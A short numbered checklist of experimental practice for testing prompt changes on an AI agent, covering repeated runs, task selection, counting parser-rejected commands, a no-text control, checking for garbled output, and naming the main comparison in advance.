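6. Run each condition several times, even at temperature zero.
7. Choose tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and count the commands that the parser rejects in each condition.
8. Compare the control with no text at all, to see whether it helps or harms by itself.
9. Read the edited prompts and some of the agent's output for garbled words and contradictions.
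10. Name the main comparison before running the test, and report how many others there were.
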